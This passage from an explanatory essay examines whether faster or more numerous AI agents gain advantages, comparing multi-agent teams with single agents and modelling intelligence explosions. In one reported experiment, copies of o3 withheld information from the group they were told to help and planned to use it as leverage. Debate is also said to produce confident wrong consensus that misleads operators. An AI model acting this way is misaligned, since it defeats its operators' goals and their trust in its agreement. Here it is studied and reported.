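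This advantage depends on being faster than the other side. If both sides become ten times as fast, neither gains an advantage, although any people supervising them have a tenth of the time to intervene. The advantage also disappears if nobody is defending the network, as in AISI's simulated attack, where success counted the same however long it took.

In financial trading, the first firm to understand an announcement can buy before the price changes, and a firm that reaches the same conclusion a minute later may earn nothing. If the slower firm ran a thousand copies of its model, they would still reach that conclusion about a minute late. But a faster model helps only with news that takes some interpretation, because simple trading programs react in millionths of a second, while a model writing 750 tokens a second needs more than a thousandth of a second per token.

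In a negotiation, a faster copy can consider more counteroffers before a deadline. This could decide the outcome between two AI systems that must reply within seconds, but it matters much less against a person who takes a day to answer. Extra copies are more useful than faster ones to a buyer bargaining with a hundred suppliers at once.

More copies can partly make up for slowness in all these contests by preparing replies in advance. If an opponent has ten plausible moves, ten copies can each prepare for one of them. Preparing for every sequence of five such moves would take 100,000 copies.

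These arguments rest more on reasoning than on measured contests. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists security response and financial research among the uses for its fast service, but that is marketing. There is better evidence that people will pay for speed. Xie and colleagues report that in April 2026, 80% of their firm's AI spending went on the fast version of Opus 4.6, which cost six times as much as the standard one. Many of the firm's engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. They chose speed over intelligence, though mainly because waiting interrupted their own work.

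### Waiting for experiments, deliveries and replies

Generating text faster shortens only the part of a job spent generating text. Cerebras compared the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on professional tasks from a test called GDPval, such as work on legal and financial documents. The Ultrafast version finished them 5.6 times as fast, compared with the advertised 14 times. On exam questions that mostly required thinking, it was 6.9 times as fast.

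Amdahl's law implies that if writing became 14 times faster and the whole job 5.6 times faster, writing had taken roughly 88% of the original time and everything else 12%. Even infinitely fast writing would then make the job only 8.7 times faster. Both speedups come from the company's own comparisons. Because 14 is a maximum, the other work may have taken less than 12% of the time.

One such delay is the wait before the first token, while the model reads the prompt. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra's *AgentX* (2026) replayed coding sessions in which the median request to one model contained 88,000 tokens and the median answer only 413. At 53 tokens a second, that answer takes 7.8 seconds to write. If the model first spends 5 seconds reading the prompt, raising the writing speed to 750 tokens a second cuts the total from 12.8 seconds to 5.6, which is only 2.3 times faster. Cerebras and Nvidia have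 announced a system that uses Nvidia's chips to read prompts and Cerebras's to write answers.

Waiting for people usually takes longer. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, then waits an hour for its manager to answer a question. Making the agent 14 times as fast shortens each cycle from 70 minutes to 61. Running six more copies on other projects would give seven times the output, as long as the manager could answer all their questions. In Liang's model, better agents reduce the human effort needed for each part of a job, but the total human effort still grows in proportion to the job's size unless the agents can do everything without instructions, checking or correction. Automated tests can take over much of the checking, but someone still has to decide what the agents should build.

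Laboratory work, deliveries and regulatory approval cause delays of days or years. Liang points out that even if an agent could design a perfect drug in seconds, clinical trials would still take years. More copies could design drugs for other diseases in the meantime, provided there were enough laboratories and patients to test them.

A faster AI might still save time by needing fewer experiments. At 90 times human speed, a copy could do a year's worth of thinking during a four-day experiment, and might use it to choose a better next experiment. More copies could do some of that thinking in parallel by analysing different explanations of the last result. Speed would add most if finding the best next experiment required a long chain of reasoning. It would add least if only an experiment could supply the missing information.

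## Do many agents together achieve more than one agent given the same computing power?

A company with a million tokens for a market report can give them all to one agent, or give 200,000 each to five agents that divide up the work. The five can search at the same time, so they will probably finish sooner, but they also have to use tokens to tell one another what they have found. Many demonstrations of agent teams don't show whether this communication is worth the tokens, because the team used far more computing power than the single agent it beat. In several experiments that gave teams and single agents similar budgets, the teams did much better on some tasks, much worse on others, and about the same or slightly worse on average.

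### Four ways to organise agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, classify teams by who can send messages to whom.

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together. This resembles making repeated attempts at a problem, but with nothing to pick out the best one.
- **Centralised:** one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, hands out the parts and checks the results, usually over several rounds.
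- **Decentralised:** every agent reads every other agent's messages, and they debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the other agents can also send some messages to each other directly.

Teams of agents that communicate more take more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent took about 7 turns per task. Small independent teams took 11 in total, decentralised teams 26, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44.

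### What copies can do that colleagues cannot

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train newcomers, and each added person increases the number of pairs who might need to talk, from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand.

Copies of a model need almost no training of this kind, because they can start with the memory of a copy that already knows the project. The operator can also stop them when the job is done. Genewein and colleagues point out that this loses nothing, because the operator can save a copy's state and resume it later. Copies with the same weights can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training would make to those weights, although this produces a new model. However, a record of one agent's decisions may not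 contain enough information for another agent to learn to make such decisions.

The copies still have to use some of their computing power to communicate, because after an hour of separate work they no longer know the same things. They can exchange full records, which takes a lot of reading, or summaries, which leave things out.

Identical starting knowledge also leads to identical mistakes. Suppose *K* copies vote on a yes-or-no question, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Their combined vote is then about as reliable as that of this many independent voters:

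*K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to 2.7 independent voters and a thousand are equivalent to 3.3. The limit for any number of copies is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

Mixing different models hasn't reliably improved results. It should make errors less correlated, but adding a weaker model also adds more errors. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research test. The centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small open models, Llama and Qwen, and found that their errors became less correlated but voting accuracy barely changed.

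### Which tasks gained and which lost

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, each as a single agent and in all four kinds of team. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools, but single agents could take more steps to make up for working alone. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

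| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
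| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. The small differences in the two software rows mean little, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks there.

The transcripts help explain the extremes. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. None has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combines the results. A single agent tended to search these sources one after another and cover each thinly.

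A single agent can build a stone wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe takes one step to find and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The others used part of the budget on messages.

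Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps and the reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial, but this did not equalise the total computing power. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), and the single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. If so, some of the gain in finance came from extra computing power, and the loss in Minecraft happened despite it.

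### Is there a point at which teams stop helping?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of more agents is roughly proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × *s*

Here *s* is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when *s* is 0.17, a score of about 45%.

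The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the crossing point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The office tasks are also an exception, since decentralised teams did better than single agents even though single agents solved 62.9% of the tasks. But the rule held for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with one of the two software tests. It seems safe to say that a team adds less when one agent already does well, but not that the benefit ends at 45%.

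The researchers' full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it. But it explained 37.3% of the variation in scores, while a simpler one using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little.

The study also found that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the transcripts, of how much extra work errors caused, rather than how often teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents failed 53%, so independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

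### Equal thinking tokens

In a stricter comparison in 2026, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 96 of their comparisons and found that the teams scored 0.7 percentage points lower on average and scored higher in 32.

Half of those comparisons used a "sequential" arrangement, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers one agent refining its own answer in stages. Without those comparisons, the teams scored 0.2 points higher. Which side is ahead therefore depends on whether the sequential arrangement counts as a team, but the difference is close to zero either way.

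The same reanalysis covers eight other studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer from one agent, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a vote among several separate answers. In the 474 comparisons where the alternative had several answers or the same budget as the team, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of cases. These figures don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of earlier claims.

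There is reason to expect such results when every agent sees the same question and documents, because a message then can't contain evidence that its reader lacks. It may still supply an argument that the reader hadn't worked out, but the reader could have used the same tokens to look for that argument itself. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can do more when the agents hold different evidence, when an outside test can reject wrong answers, or when the agents are different models that make different mistakes.

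### How discussion can lower accuracy

Suppose that in each round of a debate, an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents are right at the start of a round, that share is expected to change by:

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

The debate improves accuracy only while *p*, the share of agents that are right, is below *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the chance that a wrong agent is corrected in a round and *b* is the chance that a right agent is misled. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, this limit is 67%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round, but agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. More accurate agents have more right answers to lose, which may partly explain why Kim and colleagues' teams helped less when single agents did well.

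Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a multiple-choice exam. The debaters reached 56.7% accuracy with about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers reached 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. But debate made mistakes harder to notice. All five copies agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately. Debate would therefore mislead an operator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability much more often.

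In another of his experiments, the agents had different evidence, which should favour discussion. Five copies had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. They chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, which is worse than guessing. All five mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. A single copy that had all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens.

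A newer model would probably share its evidence more reliably. But the result illustrates a drawback of dividing up any job. Agents have to tell each other facts that a single agent would have read together, and they may leave some out. Dividing the evidence makes most sense when there is too much of it for one agent to read.

### Ten copies with a common goal

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested something close to Bostrom's "copy clan" of identical programs with one goal. Ten copies of the same model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other copies. Requesting and sending pieces was free, and all the copies were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for pieces, answered requests and submitted its work finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

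Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as this program, and its copies submitted 99.8% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3, a stronger OpenAI model, only 17%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ideal, so it could do the rest of the job. When software made the requests and the copies of o3 only decided whether to answer, o3 reached 15%. About 39% of o3's recorded reasoning passages contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. One passage called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

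Identical weights and a shared instruction were therefore not enough to make the copies cooperate. The game may have encouraged rivalry by recording each copy's revenue separately and displaying the totals. Hiding this information and some other records raised o3's output by 22%. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half the ideal.

The evidence is weak for the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance in the game was close to zero, and two of the stronger models cooperated best. All eight date from 2025, and developers can train models to share information, but an operator can't assume that copies will do so without that training.

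### Brooks's law for agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested directly for Brooks's effect in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens each team used. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. The total rose throughout.

If a job takes 80,000 tokens and divides perfectly, eight agents need 10,000 each and 32 agents need 2,500 each, while the total stays the same. A rising total means that larger teams used more tokens on the same application, probably on messages and duplicated work. But the experiment doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because tokens per agent doesn't measure the quality of the application or the time it took. A company might pay for twice the tokens to get the work done in half the time.

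Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. They estimate that a team of *n* agents takes 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns, so doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. Ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with the 7 that a single agent took. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents.

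Brooks's remedy was to organise programmers like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one person in charge. Wu and colleagues built a version with AI agents, in which a coordinator handles most of the communication, and compared it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on five applications. The team used about as many tokens as Claude Code and completed 85.7% of the required functions, against Claude Code's 82.0%. It took a third longer, mostly because of one application. A small gain on five applications is weak evidence that the team was better, but a coordinator can evidently limit communication overhead.

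### Two large jobs that agents divided up

The best-known successes involve much more work than these experiments. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends several others to search different sources at the same time, then combines what they find. The company reported that this system did 90% better than a single agent on an internal test. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so the comparison doesn't show that the team made better use of each token.

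Using multiple agents is one way to put more tokens to use. A single agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and Liu and colleagues found that coding agents gained less and less from very long sessions. Kim and colleagues' tasks needed only a few thousand reasoning tokens, which one agent can handle easily, so their equal-budget results may underestimate how well teams would do on jobs too large for one agent.

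In July 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Genewein and colleagues put the translation at about 500,000 lines of code and list it among the most demanding things current systems have done. It reportedly took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 50 workflows that ran in parallel. If all 50 ran throughout, a single workflow would have needed about 550 days to do the same work, so the main benefit of using many was time saved.

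Translating an existing program is unusually easy to divide among agents. The old code already specifies what each part has to do, so agents working on different files can consult it instead of negotiating a design. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, automatically rejects many kinds of mistakes. Tests that run the finished program can also show whether it behaves like the old one, whichever language it is written in. An agent that makes a mistake can usually fix its own file without making the others start again.

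Designing Bun in the first place was a different kind of job, because early decisions about memory or file handling affect almost everything written afterwards, and there is no older version to consult when two agents disagree. Fifty agents could each propose a complete design, but somebody would have to choose one design before most of the programming could begin. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can complete very large jobs that have a clear specification and automatic checks, but much weaker evidence about jobs that lack them.

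### Superintelligence from a collective

Genewein and colleagues treat teams of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They imagine human-level agents forming "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, that can solve problems beyond any single member. A company could design such a group, or one could emerge from a market where agents buy and sell services and prices determine which agent does what.

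They also expect central direction to work better for AI than for people. Large firms need layers of managers because a human chief executive can talk to only a few of the staff, but an AI chief executive could "talk" to every employee. However, reading takes computing power. If 10,000 agents each send a report of 1,000 tokens, the executive has 10 million tokens to read, nearly forty times the length of the sessions Epoch AI used to measure inference capacity. It could share the reading among copies of itself, but those copies would have to summarise the reports for one another, much as managers do.

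The report attributes the success of human groups mainly to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copies of an agent can clearly work in parallel, but specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because it may consist only of telling one copy that it is a tester and another that it is an architect. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a group of copies with different instructions can achieve more than the sum of its members, how to steer such a group, and how to stop a persuasive error from spreading through it.

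If specialisation makes agents more efficient, the group could use the computing power it saves to run more agents, which could specialise further. Genewein and colleagues consider this a possible form of self-improvement, but say it is unclear whether it will matter much. They also leave open whether a group's abilities would grow in proportion to its size or faster.

The experiments so far involve groups too small to settle this. Wu and colleagues' largest team had 32 agents, while the report describes collectives of millions. Kim and colleagues' formula gives about 400,000 turns for a thousand agents, or 400 each, but it comes from small teams in which everyone could easily follow the whole task. A company with a thousand employees avoids most of this conversation by splitting into departments whose staff need to know little about each other's work. None of these experiments tested whether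 a thousand agents could organise themselves in the same way on a problem that nobody had already divided up.

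## Do more automated researchers mean proportionally faster research?

The work of developing AI hasn't been divided up in advance, and its results can add to the number of automated researchers. Copies of a model may find ways to run more copies on the same chips. They may also find a better training method, and the next model may then do research that the current one can't. More copies could therefore lead to better models, which could improve their own successors.

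### A workforce that builds its own successors

Such a loop might produce an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while putting a better chip to use takes longer, since it requires factories and data centres.

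The initial increase in researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues apply Epoch AI's token-based count of digital workers to AI research, assuming that a researcher's day of work takes about 500,000 tokens. They estimate that OpenAI's chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate also assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models do.

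A larger workforce could make progress much faster without making it keep accelerating. A company might triple its pace and stay there, or triple it and then slow down as the easy discoveries ran out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without more human staff, chips or other outside inputs. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

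### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Economists usually study this problem with a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had grown greatly over the previous century, but economic growth had not sped up. One explanation is that each advance takes more research than the one before.

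To apply the model to AI, let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Let *E* be the number of researchers, adjusted for how good they are. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

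Doubling the number of researchers will probably less than double the pace of progress, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. Two teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) represents this effect with a "stepping-on-toes parameter", λ. If λ is 1, the pace is proportional to the number of researchers. If it is 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 41%, and a thousandfold increase makes it about 32 times faster, which would still fit a year's progress into less than two weeks.

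The faster pace would not last if the number of researchers then stayed the same. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate. Suppose also that the original staff would have needed a year for the next doubling. With a thousand times as many researchers, the first doubling takes about 12 days, the second 23 and the third 46. After five doublings, which take about a year in all, the company has gained a 32-fold improvement instead of a twofold one, but the growth rate is back where it started.

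### The dividing line at r = 1

Under full automation, better software increases the number of researchers. If *A* measures how efficiently the company can run a model, doubling *A* doubles the number of copies. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort. If *r* is 2, doubling the research effort doubles software quality twice.

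| λ | β | *r* | Effect of each doubling of *A* on the growth rate | Length of three successive doublings, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 6, 8.5 and 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No change | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | Rises by 7% | 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | Rises by 31% | 6, 4.6 and 3.5 months |

The first three rows all have the same amount of duplicated work. In each, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, yet progress accelerates when β is 0.4. Research can therefore fall well short of proportional returns and still lead to an explosion, if ideas get harder to find slowly enough.

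The last row comes from data on AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields by comparing growth in published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Computer vision and reinforcement learning could therefore be on either side of the line at *r* = 1.

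Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get the values in the last row. Assuming software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, they calculate that under full automation the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers.

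The timing is much less certain than the direction, because it depends on a λ of 1.40. With that value, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated one another's work and each made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They think λ and β can't be estimated separately from the data, and they hope the ratio is more reliable. But the speed of the acceleration depends on both the difference between λ and β and their ratio. If *r* stays at 1.39 and λ is 0.5, the tenfold increase takes about 3.7 years.

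### How good are the estimates of r?

Paper counts measure research effort poorly because improvements in one field often come from another. For example, language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired largely by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise their estimates, because academia has grown more slowly than AI companies, so the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

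Other errors could make *r* too high. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains credited to software may have been possible only because training runs were larger. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in large runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better software for using tools, and including them would raise *r*.

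Estimates for other fields and by other methods are inconclusive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and Tadepalli lists its range for *r* as 1 to 4. He also lists an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs. Ho and Whitfill consider the chess data much better because the programs' ratings show their strength year by year, while the data for other fields give only an average rate of improvement. But chess programs are a narrow kind of software, and there is no strong reason to expect the same returns from research on language models.

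Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using figures for OpenAI instead of paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.96. A small error in any of them could push the estimate above 1.

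### Experiments need chips too

A researcher with an idea for a better way to train AI usually has to train a model to test it. A million automated researchers would produce far more ideas than a thousand people, but an AI company with the same number of chips would have fewer available for testing, because some would be running the automated researchers.

This could be enough to prevent an explosion. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, and Ho and Whitfill put computing's share of the research input at about two thirds after some adjustments. In a simple version of the model where only the remaining third can grow, the estimates of *r* fall to a third of their value, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Progress would then slow over time.

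In that version additional researchers always raise the pace somewhat. A constant-elasticity model, which economists often use for labour and machinery, can include a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research with this formula:

pace = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so if *K* stays at 1, the pace of research can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace.

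| Increase in research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.1 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

These figures would be lower if they accounted for duplicated work and for new ideas becoming harder to find. An earlier Epoch AI article used a value close to −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end quickly. According to Forethought, estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, implying ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

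Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists usually base them on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands or more. The estimates also tend to measure the short-run effects of adding labour. Over longer periods ρ seems to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production to suit the workers they have. A factory may take years to do this, but Forethought thinks fast AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

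Forethought's strongest argument is that better algorithms can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a company can train a model of the same ability with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, so the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed down. This reply would be more convincing if anyone could say how much of that progress depended on the growth in computing power.

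Forethought also argues that manufacturing data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. A survey it cites asked eight AI researchers to imagine that everyone at a company was as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. That may be a good reason to expect an explosion, but the guess is about better researchers, so it is little evidence of how much a thousand more of the same quality would add.

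Finally, Forethought finds the ceilings implausible. It thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up progress more than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. They would also need only one successful route, and some routes may use little computing power. Forethought therefore considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, which would mean that the limit on computing power matters mainly in the later stages. But the pace of research varies considerably even within that range. By Forethought's own formula, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by 32 at ρ = 0 and by only 10 at −0.2.

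The article, labeled a rough research note, tentatively concludes that there is a 10 to 40% chance that algorithmic improvements alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the only direct estimate for AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It gives contradictory answers about whether labour can replace computing power. Ho and Whitfill explain that labour can largely replace computing power if experiments can stay small, but that each is nearly useless without the other if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this, for instance by giving researchers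 randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

### A limit on how many researchers can be useful at once

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, it could be misleading to assume that λ stays constant as the workforce grows. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity 100 engineers could double in a year. If λ is 0.5, the standard model implies that about 280 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. In reality they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could finish that in ten minutes.

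Some steps in training runs and experiments must happen one after another, so adding automated researchers can't shorten the work below the time those steps take, as in Amdahl's law. A company can't avoid this limit by trying every model at once, because a model with 10 trillion weights, each limited to two values, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions.

The researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Because new copies can start with everything an earlier copy knew, Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

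He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning anything that helps more researchers work productively at the same time. Examples are software for coordinating teams of agents and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. At any moment, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. What happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

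- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard model still holds, and progress accelerates whenever that model predicts it.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

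Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell still thinks automation will probably lead to an explosion, and he notes that researchers can also work on finding better ways to coordinate researchers. But he argues that even a reliable estimate of *r* above 1 would not be enough to predict an explosion, because the historical data come from research groups far smaller than those an explosion would involve.

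He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as reducing the computing power needed to train NanoGPT, a small language model. If 100 agents achieved much more than 10, but 10,000 achieved little more than 1,000, the limit for that problem would be somewhere around 1,000. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination software and see how far the limit moved. Every group would start from the same program, which would help separate the effect of crowding from ideas getting harder to find. The team experiments described earlier used at most a few dozen agents, mostly on other kinds of work.

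### How quickly one generation can follow another

An improvement speeds up research only once the automated researchers are using it. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so even a perfect idea for a new training method may take that long to produce better researchers. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

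Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes what would happen if the time between generations of AI had a minimum. Suppose each generation is twice as good as the last, and the gap shrinks from twelve months to six, then three, but can't go below one. Progress accelerates until the gap reaches a month, then continues at a steady doubling every month. That would still be very fast, but it would eventually slow as software approached whatever limits exist.

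Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. A small improvement in AI leads to a larger further improvement in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement in Burtsev's model can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers the company has.

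In the simplest version of this model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but doesn't change whether it is self-amplifying. That depends on how much each improvement helps the next round of research and on how quickly the research gets harder. Outsiders can easily confuse fast progress with self-amplifying progress. One company might be advancing rapidly because it keeps buying chips, while another's progress has just become self-amplifying and shows hardly any acceleration yet.

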